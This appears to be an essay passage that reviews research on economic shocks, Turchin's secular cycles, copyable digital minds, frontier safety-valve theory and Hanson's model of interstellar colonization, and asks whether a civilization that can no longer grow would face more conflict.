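World prices offer another way to study economic shocks, because a fall in the price of a country's main export makes the country poorer for reasons that usually have nothing to do with its politics. Bazzi and Blattman (2014), in *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, found that such price shocks had little effect on the outbreak of war. Collier and Hoeffler had already found no effect of export prices in their own data.

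This is evidence against the view that any loss of income makes war more likely. But income may still matter, since a fall in export prices can raise the risk of war in some ways and lower it in others.

One way falling wages can lead to civil conflict is by reducing the income people give up to join a rebellion, which economists call the opportunity cost. Rebel groups can then recruit them for less pay. *Resource Rents, Governance, and Conflict* (Collier and Hoeffler, 2005) describes low incomes and low growth in these terms. It gives the example of the Russian civil war, when desertion was ten times as common in summer as in winter. Most of the soldiers were peasants, who had far more to gain from going home at harvest time, although easier travel in summer may also have contributed to the difference.

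Higher prices can also affect conflict by making victory worth more when the winner gets to control oil wells or tax revenue. Fearon and Laitin estimate that a typical country has a 10% chance of civil war over a decade, while an otherwise typical oil exporter has a 21% chance. They think this is partly because oil makes control of the state more valuable and partly because governments that rely on oil revenue don't build strong administrations.

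Dube and Vargas found both effects in Colombia. Lower coffee prices led to more violence in coffee-growing areas, because coffee takes a lot of labour and workers who earned less gave up less by joining the fighting. Higher oil prices led to more violence in areas with oil, which employs few people but produces a lot of money to fight over. A national study that combines coffee and oil could easily miss both effects. Miguel and Satyanath cite the Colombian work alongside studies that link bad economic shocks to land invasions in Brazil, rebel recruitment in Burundi and riots in India.

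How long a shock lasts also matters. Suppose that a potential rebel would give up a year's wage $w$ to fight, and would have a chance $p$ of winning control of an income that starts at $R$ a year and grows at rate $g$. If future income counts for less at a rate $r$, the prize is worth

$$V = \frac{R}{r-g}$$

and he has a financial reason to join when $pV$ is greater than $w$. The table uses invented numbers, with $p$ and $r$ both at 10%, $R$ at 72 and growth at 2% unless the row says otherwise.

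| Situation | Wage given up | Value of the prize | Expected gain | Does he join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 100 | 900 | 90 | no |
| Drought for one year | 70 | about 900 | about 90 | yes |
| All incomes 30% lower for good | 70 | 630 | 63 | no |
| Oil boom, prize a third larger | 100 | 1,200 | 120 | yes |
| Growth ends for good, no fall | 100 | 720 | 72 | no |

A drought cuts this year's wage but barely reduces the future income that a winner would control, so it makes fighting more attractive. A lasting fall in income cuts both and leaves the balance between them unchanged. When growth ends for good, today's wage stays the same, but the income a winner would control loses value because it will never grow. By this reasoning, permanent stagnation would make a war for resources slightly less tempting.

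The calculation leaves out fear, revenge and the risk of being killed, so it can't predict whether people will fight. But it shows why evidence about sudden shocks may be a poor guide to a permanent change. Similarly, Ciccone argues that researchers need different methods to study price shocks, which tend to last, and rainfall shocks, which don't.

A weak government can matter more than wages or what rebels could gain by winning. Fearon and Laitin think income is mostly a proxy for the strength of the police and army, because income predicts war better than the share of young men or the level of schooling does. Collier, Hoeffler and Rohner (2009) likewise came to doubt that rebels' motives mattered as much as earlier work had implied.

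If so, the greatest danger may come when one side suddenly gets weaker. Fearon and Laitin observe that the European colonial powers had faced fairly little active rebellion for many years before the Second World War weakened them. The new United Nations system also favoured independence movements, and a wave of anticolonial wars followed, although oppression had not suddenly increased. They also estimate that a country's odds of civil war are about five times as high in its first two years of independence as later. A stagnant economy would produce fewer such sudden shifts, provided that the parties' relative strength also stayed the same.

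### Why a fall might matter more than a standstill

Broadberry and Wallis studied growth over several centuries and found that countries became rich mainly because their economies shrank less often, rather than because they grew faster in good years. They were explaining long-run prosperity, but their finding is also a reason to separate stagnation from shrinking when studying the link between stagnation and war.

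An economy that alternates between 4% growth and a 4% fall hardly changes in size over decades, so it looks stagnant, yet its people get poorer every second year. If growth were exactly zero every year, nobody need ever get poorer. Most poor countries have been more like the first economy. In the African rainfall data, growth averaged about −0.5% a year with a standard deviation of 7 points, so the typical stagnant country had large swings from year to year. The five-year averages that Collier and Hoeffler used would not distinguish the two kinds of economy, and at least some of the risk they attribute to slow growth may come from years of decline within slow-growing periods.

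One possible reason those years could do so much damage is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. In a simple version, a gain of $x$ feels like $x$ and a loss of $x$ feels like $-\lambda x$, with $\lambda$ greater than 1. If $\lambda$ is 2, a family that loses 5% of its income one year and regains it the next feels −10 and then +5, while a family whose income never changed feels neither.

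Miguel and Satyanath used loss aversion to defend their choice of measure. If people react to changes from what they are used to, a return to ordinary rain after a very good year can feel like a loss, even though nobody is short of rain. This would explain Ciccone's finding that conflict follows unusually wet years. But loss aversion also implies that bad shocks should have a larger effect than good ones, and in their original study Miguel and colleagues found no significant difference. Their estimates were so imprecise that they could easily have missed one. Loss aversion is therefore still a plausible explanation of the link between shrinking economies and war, but the African data don't confirm it.

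Loss aversion could still lead to conflict when the total is fixed. Suppose a loss feels twice as bad as an equal gain feels good. If five galaxies then pass from one party to another, even a fair transfer causes more resentment than satisfaction. Once there is no new territory to gain, loss aversion therefore favours leaving shares as they are. This eases tension if everyone accepts the existing division, but it is dangerous if one side thinks that division is unjust.

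People who count on 2% growth a year may experience a standstill as a loss, which is another reason conflict might be worst during the change from growth to no growth. But a civilization that can calculate billions of years in advance when its expansion will slow would have plenty of time to adjust its expectations.

### A standstill that everyone expected

At best, this research isolates the effect of sudden falls in income over a year or two in states too weak to offset them. Even that effect is uncertain, though it is clearer for conflicts already under way than for new ones. Miguel and colleagues say their method is suited to studying short-term triggers.

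None of these studies tested permanent zero growth that everyone had foreseen. Between 1945 and 2009, no country knew that its growth was over for good. A government facing a bad decade could still promise a better one, and a rebel could hope to inherit an economy that would recover. The studies therefore can't show whether losing that hope would make people desperate or remove their reason to fight.

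The finding about poverty doesn't carry over easily either. If Fearon and Laitin are right, the richest countries are peaceful largely because their governments can find and defeat rebels. Saturation would leave humans and AI systems far richer than any country in the data, but wealth alone wouldn't give them a common government strong enough to do the same.

Wealth may not remove the motive to fight. *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War* (2011) reports that in very unequal societies, ethnic groups much richer or much poorer than the national average fight more often than groups close to it. Rich groups might fight because, as Collier and Hoeffler had suggested, a wealthy region may try to secede before others can redistribute its wealth. Parties with very unequal shares of the galaxies could have the same conflict over redistribution, however much each held.

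The closest historical match to permanent zero growth is the farming society on fixed land, where for generations people did not expect to be richer than their grandparents. But harvests failed every few years, so these societies rarely experienced stagnation without decline.

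## Why did farming societies on fixed land suffer recurrent crises?

In farming societies, harvests failed far more often than governments collapsed. A drought might cause only some grumbling in one century, while an equally severe one two centuries later might help start a civil war. One school of historical researchers argues that the later drought did more damage because more people lived on the same land and more members of the upper class competed for the same privileges. They call this pattern a secular cycle, a rise and fall over two or three centuries in an agrarian state's population, wages and political order.

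Fixed resources are only part of what drives the cycle, so whether a civilization that can no longer grow would have similar crises also depends on the other causes.

### From rent to rebellion

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population grows until it presses on the food supply, so larger families use up any gain in living standards. David Ricardo, who expected this pressure to end growth altogether, showed that landlords benefit in the meantime. Suppose a family can grow ten sacks of grain a year on good land, eight on middling land and six on poor land. While good land is still free, nobody pays rent and every family keeps ten sacks. Once newcomers have to settle for middling land, a family on good land could get only eight sacks by moving, so its landlord can charge two. When the number of families grows enough that farming spreads to the poor land, every family keeps only six sacks,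 even though the fields are as fertile as before. Landlords then collect four sacks from each family on good land and two from each family on middling land.

Peter Turchin and Sergey Nefedov's *Secular Cycles* (2009), which covers medieval and early modern England, France and Russia, and ancient Rome, argues that, contrary to this reasoning, population did not settle at bare subsistence and stay there. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019), on his blog Slate Star Codex, summarizes why. People at subsistence have no reserves, so famine kills many of them, epidemics spread among the weakened, and warlords can recruit soldiers by offering a warm meal. The population therefore falls far below what the land could feed. The Black Death killed 30% to 60% of Europeans, and the Thirty Years War killed 25% to 40% of Germans. The survivors then have land to spare, and the population starts growing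 again.

The sociologist Jack Goldstone had already added the upper class and the state to this account in a 1991 book on early modern revolutions. Cheap labour and high rents make landowners rich. Their families grow, and successful commoners buy their way into the same class. High positions don't multiply as fast, partly because a kingdom has only one king and one treasurer whatever its population. The number of people seeking high positions therefore outgrows the number of positions, which is called elite overproduction. Nobles form rival networks to fight over posts, and some losers side with the peasants. Meanwhile, more elite families look to the state for jobs and more peasants are too poor to pay much tax, so the state eventually runs out of money and order breaks down.

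Famine and disease kill mostly peasants, so afterward there may be plenty of land per peasant but still too many nobles. Civil war can then continue for a century or more, until the number of nobles falls too. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, cite Russia's Time of Troubles in the early 1600s, when they say poverty among ordinary people explains neither when the violence started nor when it ended. They argue that better living standards don't restore peace until the surplus of elites is also gone.

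Slate Star Codex estimates that the growth phase lasts about a hundred years and the "stagflation" that follows lasts about fifty. During stagflation, wages are low but cities, universities and noble households still absorb the surplus people, and the period can look like a golden age to the rich. The crisis comes next, followed by a depression that may last 100 to 150 years.

### Rome in numbers

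The Roman Empire had a promising start for such a cycle. A century of civil war had cut the population by 30% before Augustus took power in 27 BC. These are the main figures that Slate Star Codex reports from the book:

| Indicator | First century AD | Second century AD |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Growing from about 40 million | Peak of 65 million around 165, then a plague that killed 30% |
| Wheat price | Stable | Doubled |
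| Legionary pay | Stable | Fell by a third |
| Consuls whose fathers had also been consuls | Fell from 46% to 18% | Rose to 32% |

The last row measures how open the top of Roman society was to newcomers, who found it easier to rise while the empire was growing than once it was full.

After the plague, state finances deteriorated, and then politics became unstable. Five emperors had ruled for a total of 84 years in the calm second century, but Rome had 27 emperors in the fifty years before 284, averaging less than two years each. Diocletian then restored central authority, 310 years after Augustus had first established it.

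The order of events fits the theory well, but two parts of the evidence are weaker than they look. Prices doubled while emperors were putting less silver into the coins, so the rise is a poor measure of how scarce grain was. It is also unclear whether the plague was part of the cycle, killing so many because people were poor and crowded, or a chance event that started the crisis and would have killed nearly as many well-fed Romans.

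### Turchin's stress index

Goldstone had proposed a single number for the pressure towards revolution, and Turchin (2013), in *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability*, revised it. Both compare revolutions to earthquakes. Nobody can predict the event that sets one off, but pressure builds slowly enough to measure. Turchin's political stress index is a product of three factors:

$$\Psi = \text{MMP} \times \text{EMP} \times \text{SFD}$$

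MMP, or mass mobilization potential, stands for popular distress:

$$\text{MMP} = \frac{1}{w}\cdot\frac{N_{\text{urb}}}{N}\cdot A_{20\text{–}29}$$

Here $w$ is the typical wage divided by GDP per person, $N_{\text{urb}}/N$ is the fraction of the population living in cities, and $A_{20\text{–}29}$ is the fraction aged 20 to 29. Badly paid young people in cities have a grievance and can gather easily.

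EMP, or elite mobilization potential, stands for competition within the upper class:

$$\text{EMP} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{E}{sN}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the average elite income divided by GDP per person, $E$ is the number of elites, and $sN$ is the number of government posts, which Turchin assumes to be a fraction $s$ of the population $N$.

SFD, or state fiscal distress, stands for the weakness of the state:

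$$\text{SFD} = \frac{Y}{G}\cdot D$$

where $Y$ is the national debt, $G$ is GDP, and $D$ is the proportion of people who distrust the government.

Because the factors multiply, doubling all three raises the stress eightfold, while a low value of one can offset high values of the others. Taken literally, the formula gives a state with no debt zero stress, however desperate its people are. That can't be right for early kingdoms that had no way to borrow, so the formula needs adapting to different societies.

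A hypothetical country of a million people, with a GDP per person of 1, shows how the elite factor works. It has 10,000 elites, who share an income of 200,000, and 5,000 government posts. Each elite person gets 20 on average, and there are two of them for every post, so EMP is 1/20 × 2 = 0.1. If the number of elites doubles while everything else stays the same, each gets only 10 and there are four for every post, so EMP is 1/10 × 4 = 0.4. EMP quadruples because elites compete for both income and office. In general, it rises with the square of elite numbers when total elite income and the number of posts are fixed.

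The model also explains why trouble comes after a golden age. Turchin assumes that elites divide whatever workers don't get. Suppose half the population works and the relative wage falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The elites' share of GDP then rises from 60% to 70%. At first this eases competition among them, and EMP falls by a seventh. But low wages also let employers and lucky commoners get rich enough to join the elite, so its numbers start to grow. An increase of only 8% returns EMP to its old level, and further growth pushes it higher.

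Growth has almost no direct role in the index. If every income doubles, $w$ and $\varepsilon$ don't change, because Turchin divides both by GDP per person. Growth makes an existing debt easier to carry, and it can raise demand for labour and so the relative wage. But the index has no term for people's sense of being better off than they used to be, which Friedman thought mattered most. If Turchin is right to leave that out, the end of growth wouldn't by itself cause conflict between humans and AI systems. That conflict would depend on how many claimants there were and how they divided the total.

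### The forecast for the 2010s

In a 2010 letter to *Nature*, Turchin forecast that the next decade would probably bring growing instability in the United States and western Europe. His forecast went against the recent trend, since unrest had been declining in the large Western countries for 25 to 40 years. But in his American data, wages, elite numbers, debt and distrust had all been moving in directions he associated with instability.

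Turchin and Korotayev checked the forecast ten years later against a database of political events compiled mostly from newspapers. They counted riots and peaceful anti-government demonstrations of at least 100 people. Both rose about tenfold in the United States after 2010, and Britain followed the same pattern. Their data ran up to 2018, and they finished the analysis in January 2020, before the pandemic and the protests over the killing of George Floyd.

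The forecast was a real but modest success, and it went against the mood of the time. It gave no figure that would have counted as failure, and its author helped evaluate it. Most of the increase was peaceful. Demonstrations were five times as common as riots after 2010, whereas riots had dominated in the 1960s. The decade therefore had many more protests but did not necessarily come closer to civil war.

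Other causes could also have produced the rise. Turchin and Korotayev found similar jumps in France, Italy and Spain at nearly the same time. Slow pressures that build up separately in each country would be unlikely to peak together, whereas the financial crisis of 2008 and the spread of social media affected all of them at once. Turchin also thinks that violence in the United States peaks about every fifty years for reasons outside this theory, and he expected the next peak around 2020, which makes it harder to attribute the rise to elites and wages.

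### How much a flexible theory can prove

Critics have asked whether Turchin and Nefedov chose cases that fit their theory. Insight Turkey's review of *Secular Cycles* calls the book's material decidedly Eurocentric. Scott Alexander, writing on Slate Star Codex, is less suspicious, since England, France, Rome and Russia are obvious choices for anyone who needs long series of prices and populations. He tried the theory on China himself and found cycles of 240, 241 and 324 years. He admits that a hostile reader could object that he treated two periods of the Han dynasty as separate cycles and two periods of the Jin as one. Turchin responds to the criticism with Southeast Asia, which was not used to build the theory. He finds repeated cycles there in Victor Lieberman's histories of Burma, Siam, Cambodia and Vietnam. This is a better test than another European kingdom would be, although Turchin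 again judged the fit himself.

Measurement is a more serious problem. Turchin and Nefedov suggest tracking instability by counting uprisings, coups and civil wars. The Insight Turkey reviewer objects that someone has to decide what counts as one, and that the terms "elite" and "state" depend on similar decisions. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander adds that the book uses different statistics for different societies, so a reader can't tell whether it left out data that didn't fit. When he looked up other indicators for Rome, none of them showed the book's four peaks.

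In *Why Theory Is Important*, a reply to Alexander's reviews of this book and a later one on the United States, Turchin says that he uses his theory to choose variables rather than searching for data series that happen to correlate, and that he published his predictions before testing them on American history. He is right that the exchange rate between the dollar and the pound, which Alexander had checked, is irrelevant. But a theory can identify instability as a variable to measure without specifying which riots to count.

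Mistakes in coding historical data can reverse a result. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* (Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, 2026) describes a 2019 study based on Seshat, the databank that supports much of this research. The study reported that complex societies appeared before belief in moralizing gods, but *Nature* retracted it in 2021 after other researchers showed that it had treated missing records as evidence that such beliefs were absent. Work on secular cycles relies on the same sort of judgement, though the study didn't address them.

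Persuasion's *There Is No Surplus Elite in America* goes further and calls Turchin's model unfalsifiable, because each of its main parts contains so many components. The theory also allows invasion, climate or powerful neighbours to lengthen, shorten or prevent a cycle, and Slate Star Codex points out that these exceptions can excuse almost any failure to fit. Goldstone (2017), in *Demographic Structural Theory*, counts it as a sign of success when a theory proves useful for purposes nobody foresaw when it was written. That standard is fair for a precise theory but too easy for a vague one to meet.

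Turchin and Korotayev reply that only the earliest tests were circular. Researchers have since examined about twenty crises in detail, most of them with data that Goldstone hadn't used. But Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos found that only 2 of 35 works on the theory set out to test it. Most applied it to a new case, which doesn't test the theory because researchers who look for an excess of elites will usually find one.

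The claim about elites can at least be tested. If Malthus's explanation were sufficient, peace should return as soon as wages recover after a population crash, whereas Turchin and Nefedov's theory implies that fighting should continue until the upper class has shrunk too. Their evidence for this prolonged fighting is much better than their evidence for cycles of a predictable length. Not every society under pressure collapses. *Crises Averted*, by Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues, describes a few that avoided collapse through reform after violence had already begun.

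### Claimants have to multiply

This cycle requires population growth as well as fixed land. In Ricardo's example, if the number of families never grows, nobody has to farm the poor land, and everyone can go on eating ten sacks forever. Similarly, the elite factor in Turchin's index rises only if elite numbers grow faster than posts and income.

Crises also seem to recur sooner when rival claimants multiply faster. The fourteenth-century historian Ibn Khaldun described dynasties in North Africa that rose and fell within about a hundred years. Turchin and Nefedov accept this and attribute the shorter cycle to polygamy, since a ruler with hundreds of concubines produces rival heirs much faster than a European king. This is only one explanation for one region, but it fits the view that growth in the number of claimants determines how often crises occur.

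Econlib (2009) quotes a more general version of this condition from Robin Hanson, who said that median world income was then about five times subsistence, but that incomes must eventually fall once the economy grows more slowly than the population could at its fastest. For a civilization that grows only by expanding through space, this could happen long before saturation. At the frontier growth rate of $3/t$, if the population grows by just 0.1% a year, resources per person start to fall after 3,000 years.

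Ordinary humans might avoid this, since people in rich countries now have few children, but Hanson doubts that low birth rates will last. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he argues that if children inherit their parents' values, the descendants of people who want large families will eventually be the majority. The Hutterites, a religious group in North America, averaged nine children per family for a century. Such a change takes many generations, but a civilization at saturation would have billions of years.

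### Copies as a population explosion

Digital minds could do the same thing in years. Hanson imagines uploads, computer models of individual human brains that behave like the originals. He asks what an uploaded contract lawyer would do if somebody offered to pay for a copy of her. The copy would start with her skills but none of her possessions. She might well agree if the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. If wages were high enough, the copy could even borrow the money for its own hardware.

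A few uploads willing to be copied would be enough, even if most refused. Each would keep copying herself until wages fell to the lowest level at which another copy still seemed worthwhile to her. Other lawyers would lose their jobs even as the number of lawyers rose, and many of those still working could be copies of one person. Lenders would prefer minds willing to work hard for little, so such minds would multiply fastest. Lineages that copied too much for its own sake would eventually run out of money.

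*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion for digital minds in general. Population changes that took centuries among humans could happen within a fraction of a human lifetime. Wages could fall to what it costs to run a mind on a computer, which may be too little to keep a human alive. If every new mind also had a right to public support, the cost of that support would grow without limit. A basic income that treated all minds equally would soon fall below what a human needs to live.

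Great wealth would not delay a return to subsistence for long. Suppose a mind has a trillion times what it needs to survive, it and all its copies copy themselves once a year, and they always divide their holdings equally. After forty years there are about a trillion minds, each with just enough to live on. Being very rich when growth ends therefore doesn't prevent Malthusian poverty unless something also limits the number of minds.

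Hanson wasn't very worried that copying uploads would lead to conflict. He expected the extra workers to increase total wealth, so humans who owned shares or land could stop working and still get richer. Uploads who chose to have many poor copies would presumably prefer that to having one rich copy. He also thought rebellion was unlikely as long as uploads lived and traded among everyone else. But his argument about wealth depends on growth. At saturation, with little left to invent, another trillion workers would add almost nothing to total wealth, so there would be almost no new gains to compensate anyone with.

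### Would limits on copying remove the pressure?

Shulman and Bostrom think limits would be reasonable, and support this with a thought experiment. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, no welfare system could survive without rules on who may do it. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to support each child, or the state might hand out a fixed quota of permits. A mind that duplicates itself might have to share its vote with its copies.

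Rules of this kind deal with part of the problem, because if a copy gets only what its maker gives it, copying makes the maker's own line poorer and takes nothing from anyone else. Turchin's account of elites suggests why that may not be enough. His "aspirant elites" include the younger sons of great families, who grow up expecting a high position and don't inherit one. Hanson's copied lawyer is in much the same situation, since she remembers having a career, a home and a spouse that all belong to the original. The comparison is an inference that neither writer makes, but a copied governor could be a more dangerous rival than a younger son, because the copy would have all the governor's experience and connections but no office.

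Competition can also increase even if the population doesn't grow. Commoners who earn degrees or fortunes begin to seek high office, and elite families come to expect higher incomes as they compete to display their wealth. A strict cap on population would keep wages from falling to subsistence, but people could still want more top positions than there are.

Digital minds might not have those ambitions. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented minds that want to keep the existing arrangement and pass that wish on to their successors. This would address elite overproduction more directly than any king could, although they question whether it is right to design minds to consent.

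People may also evade bans on copying. Hanson expected that without a world government some country would allow copying, and that even with one, people would copy themselves in secret. He preferred a tax on copies, though he conceded that it would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich. Even rare evasion would matter, because if one mind in a million ignored a cap and doubled its numbers every year, its copies would outnumber everyone else in about twenty years.

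But they would need hardware and energy to do so, and at saturation somebody already owns all of it. Medieval landlords had reason to welcome more peasants, because crowding raised their rents. But an owner of galaxies who had no use for more labour would lose by letting in strangers' copies, and so would have good reason to keep them out.

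## Does an open frontier reduce conflict, and does closing it bring conflict back?

Crowding on fixed land does less harm if the people it displaces can farm somewhere else. Nineteenth-century Americans widely believed that the West gave their country such an outlet, and historians have argued ever since about whether it did. The debate is relevant to the cosmic endowment because a civilization spreading through space would have an open frontier for billions of years before it closed.

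### Turner and the safety valve

Frederick Jackson Turner, a historian at the University of Wisconsin, began his 1893 lecture *The Significance of the Frontier in American History* with a notice from the US census. According to the notice, the country had a frontier of settlement "up to and including 1880", but scattered settlements had since broken up the unsettled land so thoroughly that the census would stop reporting on the frontier. The census counted land as unsettled if it had fewer than two people per square mile. Turner argued that free land, its steady retreat and the settlers' advance westward "explain American development". In later essays he credited free land for individualism, economic equality, the chance to rise and, above all, democracy.

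The narrower safety-valve claim is that open land relieves conflict by giving discontented people somewhere to go. If a badly paid mill worker in Massachusetts could always leave for a farm in Kansas, his employer had to pay him enough to stay, and the angriest workers would move west instead of striking. This version is easier to test because it implies that many eastern workers left for farms.

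### Few mill hands became farmers

In the mid-1930s Carter Goodrich and Sol Davison searched the records of the westward movement for these workers and found very few. Clarence Danhof suggested a reason in his 1941 study of the 1850s. Besides land, a settler needed tools, animals, fencing, a house and enough food to last until the first harvest, and Danhof put the total at about $1,000. A labourer earning a dollar a day would have had to save all his pay for more than three years. The Homestead Act of 1862 later offered settlers 160 acres almost free, but they still had to pay for everything else.

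Fred Shannon's 1945 "post mortem" on the theory was harsher. He estimated that between 1860 and 1900 at least twenty farmers moved to town for every industrial worker who moved to the land. If anything, the cities had been the safety valve for unhappy farmers. Open land did not prevent labour conflict either, since the great railway strike of 1877 broke out while the West still had plenty of open land.

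Later defenders, including Norman Simler and Ellen von Nardroff, replied that the West could have kept wages up even if no mill workers moved there. Suppose 100 farmers' sons come of age in an eastern county where 40 farms fall vacant. If they can't go west, 60 of them look for work in town. If 30 of those 60 go west instead, the mills have half as many applicants and may have to pay more. Western land and minerals also made American labour more productive, so employers could afford to pay more.

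This is sound economics, but it is much harder to test than the original claim because there is no America without a West to compare. Some indirect effects also had the opposite effect on wages. Cheap western grain drove eastern farmers off their land and into the towns, and the promise of land attracted immigrants, many of whom ended up in factories. Even if the frontier raised wages overall, that wouldn't show that it reduced conflict, because American workers earned well by European standards and their strikes were still unusually violent.

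### Habits that outlasted the frontier

Turner's broader claim about character has better evidence. In *Frontier Culture*, Bazzi, Fiszbein and Gebresilasse (2020) tracked the frontier from 1790 to 1890 and calculated each US county's "total frontier experience", the length of time it had been part of the frontier. A county counted as frontier while it lay within about 100 kilometres of the frontier line and had fewer than six people per square mile.

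People on the frontier were more individualistic than other Americans, judging partly by how often they gave their children unusual names. More than a century after the frontier closed, residents of counties that spent longer on the frontier are still more individualistic and more opposed to redistribution. Bazzi and colleagues suggest that frontier individualism arose because independent people were more likely to move there, self-reliance benefited them once they arrived, and settlers could reasonably believe that effort would make them better off.

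The last reason fits the American survey by Chinoy and colleagues. People whose families had moved up were less likely to see life as zero-sum, and zero-sum thinkers wanted more redistribution. An open frontier may have made other people's gains look less threatening, but this is an inference from two sets of correlations, and neither study measured conflict.

If these habits persist, they could make the end of expansion harder to manage. A society with nowhere left to expand has to settle more disputes by sharing, and people whose grandparents solved problems by moving on may be bad at that. Bazzi and colleagues found that counties with more frontier experience practised less social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic. This suggests that a century of frontier culture can weaken collective action for a century afterwards.

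Historians on Twitter attacked the *Frontier Culture* paper. *On the Frontier Thesis*, a blog post about the dispute, takes no side in it but calls Turner's thesis outdated. Critics often complain that Turner treated the West as empty.

### Whose land it was

Indigenous peoples lived on most of the frontiers in the Americas. *The Myth of the Frontier* (García-Jimeno and Robinson, 2011) notes that settlement came with the seizure of their land and often their annihilation. In December 1890, the year of the census Turner cited, US soldiers killed well over a hundred Lakota men, women and children at Wounded Knee. Even if free land did calm the eastern cities, it did so partly by moving the violence west and directing it at Indigenous peoples.

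Settlers also fought each other over the land. Whether slavery would be legal in the western territories mattered greatly to the rest of the country, because every new state got two senators. Pro-slavery and anti-slavery settlers killed each other in Kansas in the 1850s, and Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860 on a promise to keep slavery out of the territories. Southern states began to secede within weeks. The frontier wasn't the only cause of the Civil War, but it helped start the deadliest conflict in the country's history, so it is hard to describe it as a safety valve. The two sides were fighting over who would control the country once people had filled it, even though neither was short of land.

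García-Jimeno and Robinson add that the United States was not unusual in having a frontier. They estimate that 72.5% of its land was frontier in 1850, compared with 74.8% of Brazil's, 85.3% of Canada's and all of Uruguay's. They argue that countries differed in who got the land. The United States passed laws that opened it to ordinary settlers. In Latin America, only Costa Rica and Colombia enforced similar laws. Elsewhere in the region, powerful families mostly divided the frontier among themselves, and poorer settlers struggled to keep the land they had cleared.

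They tested a version of this idea on 21 countries with the equation

$$y = \alpha + \beta F + \gamma C + \delta\,(F \times C)$$

where $y$ is income per person in 2007, $F$ is the share of land that was frontier in 1850, and $C$ measures the limits on the ruler's power in 1850, from 1 for none to 7 for strong ones. The predicted effect of a larger frontier is therefore $\beta + \delta C$. It came out negative for countries with a score of 1, which were nearly half the sample, and positive for those with higher scores. For democracy since 1900, a larger frontier was never harmful, but it helped more where rulers had faced stronger limits. The results for inequality were not robust.

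García-Jimeno and Robinson call their findings tentative, and their test measured limits on rulers rather than land laws, so it doesn't quite match their explanation. Costa Rica and Colombia, which allocated land fairly openly, scored only 3, while Honduras scored 5 even though it isn't one of their examples of open allocation. Only the United States and Canada scored 7, which gives two unusually rich countries a lot of influence over the result. But the historical point doesn't depend on this test. Rulers with few limits could use a frontier to reward their supporters, and García-Jimeno and Robinson think that a frontier used this way may have been worse than none.

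### What followed the closing

The decade after 1890 brought a severe depression, a national railway strike that federal troops broke, and growing hostility to immigrants. These events fit the safety-valve theory, but the depression alone could explain much of the conflict. The frontier also closed less abruptly than the census implied, since settlers claimed more land under the Homestead Act after 1890 than before.

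In *The End of the Myth* (2019), the historian Greg Grandin argues that expansion had let Americans push their conflicts over race and class outward instead of resolving them. Once the continent was full, wars and markets abroad served the same purpose, starting with the war against Spain in 1898. In Grandin's view, this outlet failed too after the Iraq war and the financial crisis of 2008, and the anger turned inward. The wall on the Mexican border then replaced the frontier as the national symbol.

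Grandin's account explains why domestic peace didn't collapse in 1890, and he is surely right that many Americans looked overseas for a new frontier. But almost any later history would fit the account, which weakens it as evidence about closing frontiers. A war abroad could be taken as a sign that the country was still exporting its conflicts, and unrest at home as a sign that it no longer could. More than a century also separates the closing from its supposed result, which leaves room for many other causes.

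### From the Great Plains to Mars

Walter Prescott Webb had already extended Turner's thesis to the whole of Western civilization in *The Great Frontier* (1952). After Columbus, Europeans seized several times as much land as they had at home, and Webb thought this windfall produced a boom that lasted four centuries. He saw individualism, capitalism and democracy as products of the boom and doubted that they would survive unchanged after it ended.

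Western Europe and the United States then had two decades of exceptionally fast growth under democratic governments, with almost no new land. This counts heavily against Webb, at least as a forecaster. Invention had the effect that he thought only land could have. This history is less reassuring about a civilization at technological maturity, which would have no new land and very little left to invent.

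The aerospace engineer Robert Zubrin, who campaigns for the settlement of Mars, has argued since the 1990s that Western societies have become less inventive and less free since their frontiers closed. He expects a labour shortage on Mars to raise wages, reward invention and make every settler valuable. He has also argued that people who believe resources are fixed will come to treat each other as enemies.

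Scarce labour doesn't always make workers free, however. García-Jimeno and Robinson mention the Black Death. The labour shortage it caused helped to end feudalism in Britain, where peasants were relatively well organized, but eventually led to a new serfdom in eastern Europe, where they weren't. A Martian settler might be in a position more like that of the eastern European peasants, because anyone who quarrels with the owner of the air supply can't leave and live off the land.

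### The race for unclaimed stars

Webb and Zubrin both see a frontier as a source of wealth and freedom. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) describes one that consumes most of what its settlers produce. Its model starts with "seeds", small craft that land at a star, build a colony from local material and then launch seeds of their own. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so the first to arrive keeps it.

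The number of daughter colonies that a colony can expect to found is

$$G = \frac{R}{C \times A}$$

where $R$ is what the colony has built up by the time it launches, $C$ is the cost of one seed, and $A$ is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip. A colony that waits longer has a larger $R$ and can found more daughters, but it falls behind.

In an invented example, stars worth settling are 100 light-years apart, seeds travel at half the speed of light, and one seed in 1,000 survives. A colony has enough resources to build 1,000 seeds after 100 years and 2,000 after 110 years.

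1. The patient colonists wait 110 years, so each of their colonies founds two more. With 200 years of flight, they advance 100 light-years every 310 years.
2. The hasty ones leave after 100 years. Each of their colonies founds only one more, but they advance the same distance every 300 years.
3. After a million light-years, the hasty colonists are 100,000 years ahead. Some of their descendants have fallen behind the leaders through accidents and delays, and have had all that time to occupy nearby stars.
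4. The patient colonists arrive to find the good stars taken.

Leaving even earlier wouldn't help, because colonies that found fewer than one daughter on average die out. So the fastest colonists who can last are those for whom $G$ equals 1. Hanson's first result is that, at the leading edge, only one of the seeds a colony launches survives to found another colony. In the example, a whole star system works for a century to launch 1,000 seeds, and 999 of them fail.

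Colonists would also devote a lot of resources to protecting their seeds. If the danger per light-year is constant and only one seed in 1,000 survives the trip, about one in 32 survives each half. A hull that halves the danger makes the whole trip as dangerous as half of it was before, so a colony needs to send only about 32 seeds instead of 1,000. It could therefore put up to about 32 times as many resources into each seed without using more in total.

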